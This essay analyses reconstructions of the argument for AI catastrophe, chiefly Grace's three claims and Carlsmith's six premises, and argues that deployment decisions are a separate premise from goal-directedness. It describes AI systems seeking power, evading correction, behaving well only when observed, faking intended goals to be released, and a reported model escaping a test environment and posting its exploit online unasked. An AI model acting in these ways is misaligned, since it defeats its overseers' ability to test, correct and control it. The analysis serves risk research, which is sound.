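# Deployment incentives and goal-directedness as separate premises in the argument for AI catastrophe

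## The argument and the terms used to take it apart

The argument for AI catastrophe is informal and goes roughly as follows. Companies are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at most kinds of mental work. The most useful of those systems will probably pursue goals, since a system that takes an objective and works out the steps alone saves more labour than one that waits for instructions. Nobody knows how to give an AI system exactly the goals its makers intend, so some systems may end up with the wrong ones. Money, computing power and protection from shutdown help with almost any goal, so a capable system with the wrong goals would have reason to seek them and to get around anyone who objected. If enough systems succeeded, humans would lose control of their future, perhaps permanently.

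This argument has no official statement. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), outlines it in three claims, drawing on "countless conversations" and general reading. The first claim derives goal-directed AI partly from economic demand. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses six premises and treats deployment separately. *Loss of control*, a more recent statement by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, contains five claims, the last of them about whether the problem is worth working on.

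All three share the worry that a capable system with the wrong goals might try to avoid being corrected, which differs from the usual fear of a machine breaking down. Carlsmith observes that nuclear contamination, by contrast, is hard to clean up but is not trying to avoid the clean-up.

### What a reconstruction is for

A reconstruction restates an informal argument as numbered premises and a conclusion. A reader who rejects the conclusion then has to say which premise is false, and both sides can ask what evidence would bear on that premise.

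*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) analyses an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must deny one of the two. Someone who denies the first premise might think the science is too hard, or that governments will ban the research. Someone who accepts the first but denies the second might think the systems' goals will leave room for humans, or that people will reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Even this short argument separates very different reasons for optimism, which depend on different evidence. A graph of AI progress, for example, is relevant to whether the science is too hard, but it is almost no evidence about whether overseers can catch a dangerous system.

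Sceptics' arguments also benefit from being split into premises. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs the view that human frailty is what makes AI dangerous, so society should work on that frailty, which is worth doing anyway, and need not spend much on AI takeover scenarios. The step from "worth doing anyway" to "need not spend much" is a separate premise that would be easy to miss in conversation, and it is the one the paper marks as open to debate.

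People leave premises out all the time. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, had several language models work through transcripts of the Lex Fridman podcast and extract 1,943 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI, along with the reasoning behind each. For 76% of the conclusions, at least one supporting premise went unstated. Speakers nearly always stated their facts and forecasts outright, but they left about a third of their causal claims for the listener to fill in. (The models supplied the missing premises on the assumption that each speaker was reasoning coherently, so the 76% depends partly on the method. Podcast guests also talk more loosely than most authors write.)

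The same researchers compared optimists with pessimists on existential risk, pair by pair. About two-thirds of the underlying disagreements were about causes or forecasts, 19% were about present facts and 11% were about values. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and about whether society could recover from a failure. Koçak and colleagues conclude that forecasts can change as events unfold and research can narrow disputes about causes, whereas disputes about values need negotiation. Whether anyone would put a dangerous AI system to use is partly a causal question and partly a forecast, so evidence can bear on it, but speakers often leave causal claims like this unsaid.

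### Conditional premises, and why people multiply them

The premises in these arguments usually come in order, and each one after the first is conditional, meaning that a reader judges its probability assuming the earlier ones are true.

Suppose a town has a 50% chance of building a footbridge, and suppose that if the bridge goes up, there is an 80% chance that commuters will use it. The chance that commuters end up walking across a new bridge is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. In symbols,

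P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

where the bar means "given". The multiplication works only if the second number really is conditional. Someone who asks "will commuters use a bridge there?" and answers 40%, on the ground that there may be no bridge, has already counted the doubt about building. Multiplying by 50% again gives 20%, which is half the right answer.

Longer chains work the same way. Cappelen and colleagues picture humanity's survival as up to four coin tosses, one for each reason for optimism above. Heads on any toss saves everyone, and four tails in a row means destruction. With fair coins, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. If each coin has a 10% chance of heads, it is about 66%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is 0.01%. A ninefold disagreement about the chance of tails on each toss becomes a 6,561-fold disagreement about the chance of destruction, so the source of the individual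 numbers matters a good deal.

The number of premises also matters. Carlsmith, who multiplies the probabilities of six premises, lists several ways the exercise can go wrong. People find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they may doubt later ones more than they should. They may also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, in which case adding premises lowers the result whatever the premises are. Two premises at 90% give 81%, and ten give 35%. But Carlsmith also points out that a short list can hide the fact that several separate things must all be true. If a single premise reads "people will build and use dangerous agents", a reader may give it 80% because the demand for agents seems obvious, without having thought about use at all. In what follows, *merging* means combining two claims in one premise when one could be true and the other false.

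Even a correct product may not give the total probability of catastrophe. Carlsmith calls the six-premise figure a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. The survival-story method may instead overstate the danger. Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, replies to Cappelen and colleagues that it will do so if their list leaves out some of the ways humanity could survive, as it may. One remedy is to add a separate term for the left-over cases. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds the probability of an existential outcome through a specified AI catastrophe to the probability of one without such a catastrophe, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human power.

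### Four terms

**Goal-directed.** A system is goal-directed if it tends to choose actions because they bring about some outcome. The everyday case is a person travelling from New York to San Francisco, who books a flight, checks the departure time and finds another flight if the airline cancels the first. Pulling a hand off a hot stove is different, since that is closer to a reflex than a plan. (Both examples are Carlsmith's.)

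Sources disagree about how much of this a system needs before it counts as goal-directed. Grace calls the concept vague and describes something like a spectrum, with a thermostat at one end and, at the other, a machine that builds a mining empire to pay for keeping your room at 68 degrees. Carlsmith excludes thermostats because they do not plan using a model of the world. 80,000 Hours sets aside the question of whether a machine "really" has goals and talks about goals because doing so helps people predict behaviour. For example, anyone who treats a self-driving car as trying to reach an address can guess what it will do when it meets an obstacle. Below, *agentic* describes a system that makes plans in pursuit of objectives and carries them out.

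A **misaligned** system behaves in ways its designers did not intend because of a problem with its objectives, rather than a lack of skill. An employee who steals from the company, for example, may be very good at the job but is working towards something the company does not want. By contrast, Carlsmith says, a trading system that tries to make money but misjudges a share price is incompetent without being misaligned. Carlsmith admits to having no rigorous rule for telling the two apart, and some cases will be hard to classify. Some misaligned systems also pose no threat to humanity. One of Carlsmith's examples is a program running an electrical grid that, in certain storms, sends electricity to only one of the two towns it should supply. People could be badly hurt, but the program does not try to gain power over anyone or keep engineers from fixing it.

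**Deployment** is the move from development and testing into a position of real influence on the world. A car maker deploys a new model when customers start driving it, not when test drivers take it round a closed track. An AI system's influence can be indirect, so a system that only gives advice counts as deployed if people act on the advice. Deployment may also have no clear start date, because a company can widen a system's access gradually.

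A **warning sign** is evidence, available before a decision, that a system may be misaligned. An everyday example is a car's dashboard light, which may mean a failing engine or a faulty sensor. The driver has to decide whether to keep driving before finding out which.

Warning signs can be hard to interpret. 80,000 Hours describes how Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic was still developing, got out of a restricted test environment and emailed a safety researcher, as the test had instructed it to. The model also posted details of its exploit on several public websites without being asked, and the posting, rather than the escape, looks like a warning sign. Carlsmith expects more capable systems to be better at anticipating which behaviour people will detect and correct, so fewer warning signs could mean either that the systems have improved or that they have become better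 at avoiding notice.

### Building a kind of system and using a particular one

With these terms in hand, it is possible to separate two questions that sound alike:

- Will people want agentic systems enough to build them?
- Will people use a particular system when there are signs that it is misaligned?

Whether people will build AI agents is a question about a whole class of technology. The answer depends on how useful agents are compared with the alternatives, and on what the available methods of making AI tend to produce. Whether people will use a particular system is a question about one decision, made with what they know at the time. It depends on how good their tests are, how much they stand to gain, and who bears the consequences if they are wrong.

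Carlsmith separates the two with an example about aeroplanes. If engineers had never learned to build planes that reliably stay in the air, we would expect people to avoid flying rather than to die in crashes all the time. They would want to fly as much as ever, but we could infer very little from that about how many would board. Similarly, showing that the world badly wants agentic AI does not yet show that it will use agentic AI it has reason to distrust.

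The two answers can also differ in the other direction. Carlsmith mentions, as an exception to the six-premise argument, that someone might develop and deploy a dangerous system simply out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive to build such systems.

The aeroplane analogy applies well to AI in one respect, which is that failures cost manufacturers money. Carlsmith puts the direct cost to Boeing of the 737 MAX crashes at around $20 billion, with tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Yet the same case shows that caution can come late, since airlines kept flying the model between the first crash in 2018 and the second in 2019. Carlsmith also takes seriously the difference that a sufficiently sophisticated AI system might behave better during a test because it has worked out that it is being observed, which a plane cannot do. The people deciding whether to use the system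 would then see a good safety record and no obvious reason to hold back. The question about use can still be answered, but not from the demand for flights.

80,000 Hours also treats the worry separately. After arguing that AI systems may seek power, it devotes a separate claim to why humans would create such systems given the risks. But the wording doesn't distinguish creating the systems from deploying them, which shows how easily an author can conflate the two even after noticing that there is something to explain.

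Several kinds of evidence bear on the argument. Reading the reconstructions can settle whether a given version has a premise about use at all. Logical analysis can test whether the conclusion still follows without that premise, but not whether the premise is true. Forecasts record how probable informed people find each premise, which is evidence about opinion and only indirectly about AI. Formal models can show under what assumptions a self-interested developer would release a risky system, and experiments can show what people choose in a simplified version of that decision. Companies' past decisions about their own products are the most direct test of behaviour under real commercial pressure, but they cover only existing systems, none of which has disempowered humanity.

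## The three-claim version, which derives goal-directedness from economic demand

Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, wrote out the argument for AI catastrophe in August 2022 in order to look for holes in it. Her outline has three claims, in which "superhuman" means somewhat more capable than the most capable human:

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system is likely to be goal-directed.
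2. If people build goal-directed superhuman systems, the outcomes those systems want will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe.
3. If most of those systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because a set of them could take control of it from humans.

Every claim begins with "if", so the argument concludes only that the future will probably be bad if people build superhuman AI. Grace leaves the question of whether they will build it outside the argument.

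### Why expect the systems to have goals?

One of Grace's three grounds for the claim about goal-directedness is economic demand. A system without goals might do nearly as much of the mental work as an agent, but a person would still have to decide what steps would achieve the objective and ask for each one. The buyer of an agent pays to have that strategy automated as well. For example, a shopkeeper would have to ask a system without goals for an advert, a price comparison and a stock forecast, but could ask an agent for higher profits.

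Training is another reason to expect goal-directed systems. Developers adjust a machine-learning system until it scores well, rather than writing out the behaviour they want line by line. A system that pursues some goal may score well, so training could produce goal-directed systems even if nobody wanted them. Grace doesn't know what kind of system training most naturally produces, and guesses that the systems of 2022 were closer to bundles of reflexes.

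The remaining ground, known as coherence arguments, is that a weakly goal-directed system could make itself strongly goal-directed. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples will pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit they started with and less money. A capable system with preferences like these has a reason to make them consistent. If it keeps doing so, it may become a utility maximiser, which always does whatever scores best on one fixed ranking of outcomes, given its beliefs.

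Grace agrees that there is some pressure in this direction but doubts that it reliably leads to the end point. Suppose the system above also likes oranges exactly as much as bananas. It notices that it sometimes ranks oranges above pears and sometimes below them, so it decides to value the two equally. The loop from apples to bananas to pears and back to apples remains, so the system is as incoherent as before.

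Of these reasons to expect agents, only the economic one depends on what customers want. If no customer would buy agents, that reason would disappear, but training could still produce an agent by accident.

Grace's outline gives three reasons for the claim about bad goals. Useful goals that are also safe seem hard to find, dangerous goals that are useful for a while seem easy to find, and nobody has a procedure for giving a powerful system any particular goal. Carlsmith illustrates the last problem with a system trained to find the exit of a maze. If a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze, the system may learn to look for green arrows, and nobody will find out until it is put in a maze where the arrow is somewhere else. As for taking control, superhuman AI might do it quickly, through new technology or by repeatedly improving itself, or slowly, by accumulating money and influence.

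### The steps that take use for granted

The argument begins with "if superhuman AI systems are built", but a system can be built without being deployed. Suppose a company trains a superhuman system, finds that it behaves strangely in tests, and leaves it switched off. The "if" is satisfied, but the system can't take control of anything while it is off. For a takeover to follow, either the system must get out by itself or somebody must give it access to money, machinery or people who act on its advice. The three claims don't include the premise that anybody will give it this access.

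Grace's example of a dangerous but temporarily useful goal comes closest to filling the gap. An AI whose sole objective is to maximise a company's revenue might make money for some time, then gather enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harm society. The company has a motive to use the AI because the profit comes before the harm. But the example starts with the AI already in use, so we don't learn whether managers had seen anything worrying beforehand, or whether they would still have launched it if it had, for instance, forged an invoice during testing. The example shows only that bad goals can be profitable for a while, which is all Grace needs it to show at that point in the outline.

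The third place is the takeover claim, which is about a set of AI systems "of a scale likely to occur". That scale depends on how widely people use them. Grace objects that the argument includes no estimate of this scale. She says AI systems that together are slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann probably can't take over the world, while systems as capable as a million present-day civilisations probably can. It also matters how much of their work is goal-directed, and how much of it serves their own goals rather than the ones people gave them. She presents this as a question about the amount of mental labour. That amount depends on how many copies people run and which jobs they assign to them, so any forecast of the scale includes a forecast of deployment.

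### How deployment returns in the objections

The outline has no premise about use, but Grace's objections to it often involve the subject. The longest passage is under goal-directedness, where Grace points out that a system can reliably bring about some result without being a utility maximiser. A household robot might follow a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north", and keep the house tidy without ever looking for strange new ways to make it tidier. Buyers might get most of what they want from such a machine. And if utility maximisers are hard to use without great destruction, people have a reason not to make them. The same flaw would also cause smaller departures from what the user wanted, so it could put buyers off even without destruction on a global scale. Grace compares these buyers to employers, who often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff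 who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

According to this objection, buyers will want goal-directed systems, but not the most dangerous kind. The objection also makes two of the claims depend on each other, which is not clear from the numbered list. Buyers hold back because they expect the systems to have bad goals, which is the next claim. Stronger evidence for bad goals should therefore weaken demand, provided that buyers see the evidence and would suffer the consequences themselves. Someone who accepts both claims, and relies on demand for the first, needs a premise about use that explains why buyers either didn't notice the bad goals or didn't mind them.

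Grace adds that the market will probably settle on more agency than is socially optimal, because some of the harm falls on people other than the user, though she sees no reason to expect a very high degree of agency. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a firm can choose one of three systems and bears a tenth of the harm its choice causes.

| System | Value to the firm | Total harm | Firm's share of the harm | Net for the firm | Net for everyone |
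|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Moderate agent | 9 | 10 | 1 | 8 | −1 |
| Strong agent | 12 | 100 | 10 | 2 | −88 |

The firm picks the moderate agent, even though everyone taken together would be better off with the tool. This matches Grace's remark, but only because the firm bears enough of the harm to make the strong agent a worse choice for it. If its share of the harm were 1%, the strong agent would be worth 11 to the firm and the moderate one 8.9, so it would choose the strong agent. Grace's reassurance that the market will stop short of strong agents therefore depends on who bears the losses, and in the worst outcomes most of the losses fall on people outside the firm.

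*Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a related problem, a "dangerous valley" in which better alignment can make a system safe enough that its developer wants to deploy it, but not safe enough for its deployment to benefit society. In the table, suppose researchers cut the harm from the strong agent from 100 to 30. With a 10% share of the harm, the firm now gets 9 from the strong agent and switches to it from the moderate one. The safety improvement therefore lowers the total for everyone, including the firm, from −1 to −18. Grace applies the reasoning about harm to others to the choice of what kind of system to make, but it applies just as well to whether to release an existing one.

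Later in the same part of the essay, Grace imagines a world where the forces pushing towards goal-directedness are weak. In this scenario, most demand is for systems like GPT or DALL-E, which turn an input into an output. Perhaps the world was heading for more agents, but ethical and safety concerns reduced the desire for them, and companies found it easy enough to make something else. Grace describes this as a possibility and doesn't predict it. If it happened, safety concerns would have made the goal-directedness claim false for most of the economy by changing what people wanted to build, before anyone had to decide about a particular suspicious system.

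The use of AI systems also comes up briefly in the discussion of bad goals. Grace thinks that an AI trained on human examples might end up with values close to human ones, unless training accidentally produces a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goals so that people will free it. She raises this exception to explain how far an AI's values could be from the intended ones. But the pretence works only if somebody decides to free the system, and that person will be looking at evidence the system has arranged.

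Grace addresses this most directly in a short passage headed "Trust", under the claim that AI could overpower humanity. She says AI systems have a serious disadvantage as employees because humans don't understand them well enough to know what they value or how they will behave. A slightly misaligned system is worth less because it does the job less well. Even a perfectly aligned one has an expected cost if nobody can verify that it is aligned. So where trustworthiness matters and AI agents are not hugely better than people using less goal-directed tools, employers may often choose the people. Grace is cautious about this argument, since an AI might be useful enough that an employer accepts the risk.

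The takeover claim is that the systems would overpower humanity if most of them had bad goals. Even if such systems would win a contest with humanity, the passage on trust gives a reason to think that people would keep many of them out of it. This reason concerns the argument's unstated step from building the systems to their overpowering humanity. It applies equally to safe systems, because nobody can tell them from dangerous ones.

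Grace broadens this point by arguing that people get most of their power from their place in society. A person's influence depends on whether others employ them, pay them and listen to them, and humans may decide not to offer AI systems much of this. She imagines AI systems that own no property, cannot vote and are widely distrusted, but speak so persuasively that there is a constant risk of someone giving them power. Here too, the outcome depends on what people let the systems do, though the heading is about how intelligent the systems are.

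Because these points are scattered through the essay, readers never have to consider their combined effect. Distrust appears in one part as a reason for lower demand for agents and in another as a reason for their slower rise to power. A reader who estimates each claim separately could count the same distrust twice, or leave it out of both estimates by assuming each time that it belongs in the other.

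### What the replies say about it

Two months later, Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, defended a modified version of the argument. They call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably ensures that some objective is achieved. This is a weak standard, and they expect people to build systems that meet it simply because people want things done. If an AI only suggests plans and a human carries them out, they count the human and the AI together as the goal-directed system.

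This definition resolves Grace's worry that "goal-directed" could mean several things, but it obscures the question about use. A person who reads an AI's plan and decides whether to follow it can refuse. If the definition counts that person as part of the system, the refusal looks like the system failing to reach its objective, even though it may be what prevents a disaster.

Jenner and Treutlein also argue that people will keep building more capable AI, a step that Grace's outline lacks. Some objectives, such as preventing all diseases, are difficult in themselves, while others become difficult through competition. An AI that places adverts very well may be enough to win an election, but once the other party has one too, winning requires a more capable AI. At some point, they argue, the objectives people care about will be harder to achieve than disempowering humanity.

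They then accept Grace's disincentive, that people probably won't make an AI system if they know it will turn out badly, but describe two ways things could still go wrong without anyone knowing. People might fail to notice that outcomes are getting worse and drift slowly into a world with almost no value. Or alignment methods might work well up to some level of capability and then fail suddenly, too late for anyone to fix them.

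This is a good but incomplete answer to why anyone would deploy a dangerous system. Jenner and Treutlein give it while explaining why people will build more capable AI, and they don't mention that deployment needs its own premise. Their answer also covers only people who are mistaken, not a developer who sees the warning signs and goes ahead anyway. Because their version of the argument concerns ever more capable systems, they don't go through each of Grace's objections about overpowering humanity, so they don't reply to the passage on trust.

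The missing case came up in the comments. One of the two authors wrote that people are more likely to avoid deploying a model if they can tell it isn't aligned. A commenter replied that people already can't tell whether a model is aligned, that this won't stop deployment, and that people won't be careful enough even when they can see things going wrong. Both agree that there is demand for AI agents, but they disagree about how people respond to warning signs.

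Other defenders of the argument think that demand hardly matters. They expect the dangerous systems to have rewritten themselves many times, and they expect this process to produce utility maximisers whatever customers prefer. They allow that trust and reliability could push towards less agency if AI improves gradually, with an economy of half-agentic systems producing the next generation. If they are right about self-rewriting, Grace's disincentive doesn't undermine the goal-directedness claim, but the argument still requires somebody to let a system rewrite itself or fail to stop it.

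### Refusing to build, and going ahead anyway

It would be unfair to blame Grace for the missing premise, since she was restating a case already in circulation. She says that a gap in the case may well be fillable, and concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, although she doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. Two of her other essays deal directly with why people would or wouldn't go ahead with a dangerous technology.

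*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues that if some kind of AI would, as far as anyone can tell, leave its own creators much worse off overall, then it is about as worthwhile as a machine for spreading caviar on roads. People might build it by mistake, but no "deep economic force" pushes them to. Grace compares this to how little sand people eat worldwide, which required no treaty because eating sand is in almost no one's interest and people know it.

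She then asks whether technologies become unavoidable when the apparent rewards are large, and lists valuable ones that she thinks people have held back over safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, human cloning and geoengineering. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Researchers working on recombinant DNA organised a moratorium on their own work. The list is good evidence that strong demand doesn't guarantee a product, but weaker evidence about what a company will do without outside pressure, since in several of the cases the restraint came from regulators or public disapproval. Grace also suspects that people who worry about AI tend to treat any nonzero force as unlimited, so they assume the economic reasons to build dangerous AI will outweigh any finite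 economic reason to avoid it.

Competition is the usual reply, and Grace answers it with three small games. In an arms race, building costs one unit, and a side that builds alone takes the other side's ten. In what she calls the suicide race, any building destroys everything, so both sides lose ten and a builder loses the cost as well. Her last game has a 50% chance of destruction if anyone builds, and otherwise goes like the arms race. The payoffs to one side are:

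| | Arms race | Suicide race | 50% chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only you build | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |
| Only the other side builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whatever the other side does, building is the better choice in the arms race and holding back is the better choice in the suicide race. With a 50% chance of destruction, it is better to build if the other side will (−6 rather than −10) and to hold back if it won't (0 rather than −1). If the chance of destruction is *p*, building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, which is better than 0 only when *p* is below 45%. Building against a rival who builds is worth −1 − 10*p*, which is better than −10 when *p* is below 90%. So with these payoffs, both sides would hold back across a wide range of *p*, from 45% to 90%, if each could trust the other to do the same.

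Grace says she made up the payoffs, and the real thresholds could be very different. She argues that having a rival doesn't by itself make it rational to race. But in all three games "build" is a single move and the destruction follows at once, so neither side can build a system, test it and leave it switched off. With that option, a side might build in more cases and use the system in fewer, but the games can't show how many.

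Grace does allow that people might still deploy an unaligned superintelligence. Some might mistakenly think it would be a great thing to deploy, and these are the people Jenner and Treutlein have in mind. For others, deploying it might really be worthwhile, because the harm won't come for a while and they care a great deal about, for example, a shot at scientific success.

Two years earlier, in *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) described someone in the second group, a business owner called Bob who is deciding whether to get an AI system that devises business strategy. The system will make the difference between a thriving business and a struggling one. Bob suspects that if many people do the same, the AI systems will control everything within several hundred years. Grace says he probably doesn't hesitate, just as businesses don't hesitate to use petrol vehicles even when the people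 in those businesses believe climate change will be a massive catastrophe in hundreds of years.

Grace uses Bob to question the habit of sorting AI disasters into misuse, where the people involved wanted the bad outcome, and misalignment, where only the AI did. Bob's case requires both that the AI want something bad for humanity and that Bob prefer a good business to a good distant future. She thanks Carlsmith for the conversation that led to the post, and Carlsmith's report also mentions decision-makers who profit in the short term from a system that will seek power later.

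In the earlier table's terms, Bob's share of the harm is close to zero, so the disincentive meant to reduce demand for dangerous agents barely affects him. Better testing wouldn't stop him either, since he already suspects what the systems will do. Grace suggests that leaving the decision to Bob may itself have been an accident by the technology's makers or by legislators, who could have changed what he was free to buy.

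## The six-premise version, which treats deployment separately

Grace describes Bob, a business owner who buys an AI system despite suspecting where it will lead, in a short essay and not in the three-claim outline. Carlsmith's report has a whole chapter on decisions like Bob's, between one on why misaligned systems may be hard to avoid and one on whether people could stop such systems once they were in use.

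The report is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It makes plans in pursuit of objectives. Its model of the world is also accurate enough to predict what it could do with more power, or what would happen if it resisted being switched off. The Go program AlphaGo isn't an APS system because, although it plans its moves, it has no model of anything beyond the board.

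Carlsmith worries that some APS systems will be *practically PS-misaligned*, where PS stands for power-seeking. On at least some of the inputs it will meet if deployed, such a system would seek power in ways its designers did not intend. A system that would do so only in situations that never arise is practically aligned.

### The six premises and their numbers

In April 2021, Carlsmith gave each premise a credence, or subjective probability, conditional on the earlier ones. All six premises concern the period up to 2070.

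| | Premise | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | Practically PS-aligned APS systems are much harder to build than practically PS-misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
| 4 | Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways, doing more than $1 trillion of damage between them. | 65% | 14% |
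| 5 | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

The total is about 5%, to which Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for disasters that don't quite fit the premises. At the time, his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. Setting every premise low or high gave totals from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, but the report gives no new figures for the separate premises. The credences in the table therefore date from before ChatGPT, and are now mainly useful for showing which premises one careful author found most doubtful.

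Most of those doubts were about something other than demand. Someone who is now certain of premises 1 and 2 but keeps Carlsmith's 2021 figures for the other four gets 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 10%. So on those figures, a world that could build these systems and had strong incentives to do so would still have about a 90% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe.

### Why build agents at all?

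Premise 2 needs an argument because a company can automate a lot of skilled work without agents. Translating a document or classifying a protein doesn't seem to require a plan, and specialised machines are often more efficient than general ones. Carlsmith expects non-agentic systems to do a lot of the economy's work, but gives three reasons to expect APS systems as well.

Carlsmith's main reason for expecting people to build goal-directed systems is that they would be useful. Launching a product, running an experiment or winning an election takes many steps in an unfamiliar situation, with few chances to start again. A system that can predict the results of its actions and choose between them is suited to this kind of work. Carlsmith is wary of pressing the point too far, because people have a poor record of guessing which abilities a machine will need for a job. The self-driving cars of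 2021, for example, managed with very little of the broad understanding of their surroundings that human drivers rely on.

A company might also assemble an agent from parts that are not agents. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a company replaces its chief executive's long-term planning with several systems. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. Together they try to raise earnings, although none of them does so individually. A human could do one of these jobs and check the rest, but Carlsmith expects pressure to remove people as they become the slowest part of the process.

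Available techniques are another reason. Developers have little training data for most useful tasks, so the most efficient method may be to train one general agent with a broad picture of the world and then adapt it to each job. If its training data is a large part of the internet, it will be hard to keep the agent from learning about its own situation.

Agency could also be a by-product of sophistication. A developer might train a system only to predict text and end up with one that makes plans internally, because planning helps it predict. The developer may not be able to tell that this has happened.

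Carlsmith uses the word "incentive" broadly enough to cover all of this. If people will pay a lot for tables, including flammable ones, and tables are cheapest to make from flammable wood, he would say that there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if customers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones. Similarly, there can be incentives to build agents that nobody asked for. Customers may only want their letters drafted, but the cheapest system that drafts them well may be one that plans.

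Grace treats the effects of training as a separate reason to expect goal-directed systems, but Carlsmith counts them as incentives. A reader who takes "incentive" in its everyday sense, as something buyers or sellers want, will probably give premise 2 a lower probability than Carlsmith's meaning warrants.

Flammability in the table example corresponds to agency in premise 2, but the example can also mislead readers into comparing it with misalignment, because flammability is a danger. The example assumes that people will buy flammable tables, and the equivalent assumption about misaligned AI is the one in doubt. If the new tables kept catching fire, customers might go back to their old ones, however cheap the new ones were.

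### How a dangerous system comes to be used

Carlsmith begins the deployment chapter with reasons to expect caution. If nobody can give house-cleaning robots the right objectives, he expects companies to struggle to make profitable robots, rather than lots of robots to kill people's cats. Even a reckless company has little use for a product that plainly doesn't do what it should. He is more worried about systems he calls *superficially attractive to deploy*, which are useful and behave well enough in testing that somebody wants them.

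It matters when the bad behaviour appears. Carlsmith calls the inputs on which a system would seek power its "bad inputs". If one comes up in testing, the developers have a chance to notice and correct the problem while they still have a good deal of control. The system might also escape or gain influence at this stage without anyone releasing it, which he calls unintentional deployment. If none comes up, or if the developers miss the result, the system may reach the public and encounter bad inputs there. The developers would see the same test results whether the system had been hiding something or had behaved well only because the tests didn't cover the situation it later met.

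Carlsmith then asks why the people in charge would deploy a system that is practically PS-misaligned. Part of his answer is that they may mistakenly believe it is aligned. They may have made little effort to test it, or had poor tools for testing. The world may differ from their test conditions, or the system may have deceived them. If they have never seen this kind of failure before, they may not think to look for it.

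The other part is what decision-makers stand to gain or lose. They may want profit, prestige, power for their company or country, or a cure for a disease, and they may be afraid of falling behind. They may also hold back for fear of lawsuits, regulation, damage to their reputation or danger to their own families, or out of concern for everybody else. Some gains, like Bob's profits, don't depend on alignment. Decision-makers may also expect any failure to be rare, or small enough to contain.

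Carlsmith puts these considerations in a diagram, but a formula makes it easier to see how they interact. Let *p* be the probability that the decision-makers assign to the system being misaligned. Let *A* be what they gain if it is aligned, *B* what they gain even if it is misaligned, and *C* the costs they would bear from misalignment. To them, deployment is worth

(1 − *p*) × *A* + *p* × (*B* − *C*),

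and they deploy if this is more than they expect from the best alternative, such as further testing or scrapping the project.

Suppose, for illustration, that *A* is 10, *B* is 4, *C* is 40 and the alternative is worth nothing. Deployment is then worth 10 − 46*p*, so the company deploys if it believes *p* is below about 22%. If it estimates 5% from its tests when the evidence supports 50%, it deploys by mistake. Suppose that for another company *C* is only 4, because most of the damage would fall on other people. Deployment is worth 10 − 10*p* to this company, so it deploys even if it is 90% sure that the system is misaligned. Better tests could prevent the first company's mistake, but they would not change the second company's decision.

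### What makes a bad decision more likely

Carlsmith picks out four risk factors: externalities and competition, the number of actors, usefulness, and deception.

Most of the harm from Bob's system is an externality, meaning that it falls on other people. Carlsmith too compares AI with climate change, but he points out that a severe AI failure could hurt the people responsible quickly and directly, which emissions rarely do, and that this should make them more careful. Still, a single deployment may add little to the overall danger, so each developer can reasonably regard its own contribution as small while the total keeps growing.

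Competition gives a company more to lose by waiting. In the example above, suppose that the first company would lose 5 by letting a rival get ahead. It will now deploy if *p* is below about 33%, up from 22%, although the system is no safer than before. If its rival responds by cutting its own safety work, the company has even more to lose by waiting, and Carlsmith describes how this could turn into a spiral. As a reason for doubt, he points out that being first to market is valuable in the pharmaceutical industry too, yet drug companies have not raced to the bottom on safety, perhaps because regulation, liability and market pressure prevent it. Whether AI companies face similar limits depends on particular laws and markets, so we can't determine it from a general argument about races.

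The number of actors matters because it takes only one to deploy a dangerous system. If 20 developers each have a 5% chance of doing so, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real decisions wouldn't be fully independent. For example, Carlsmith notes that if alignment turned out to be easy, it would probably be easier for everyone. He also draws a comparison to the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the first developer to deploy a risky system may be the one that most overestimated its safety. Developers who put fewer resources into safety can also put more into capability, so the least careful may end up with the most powerful systems.

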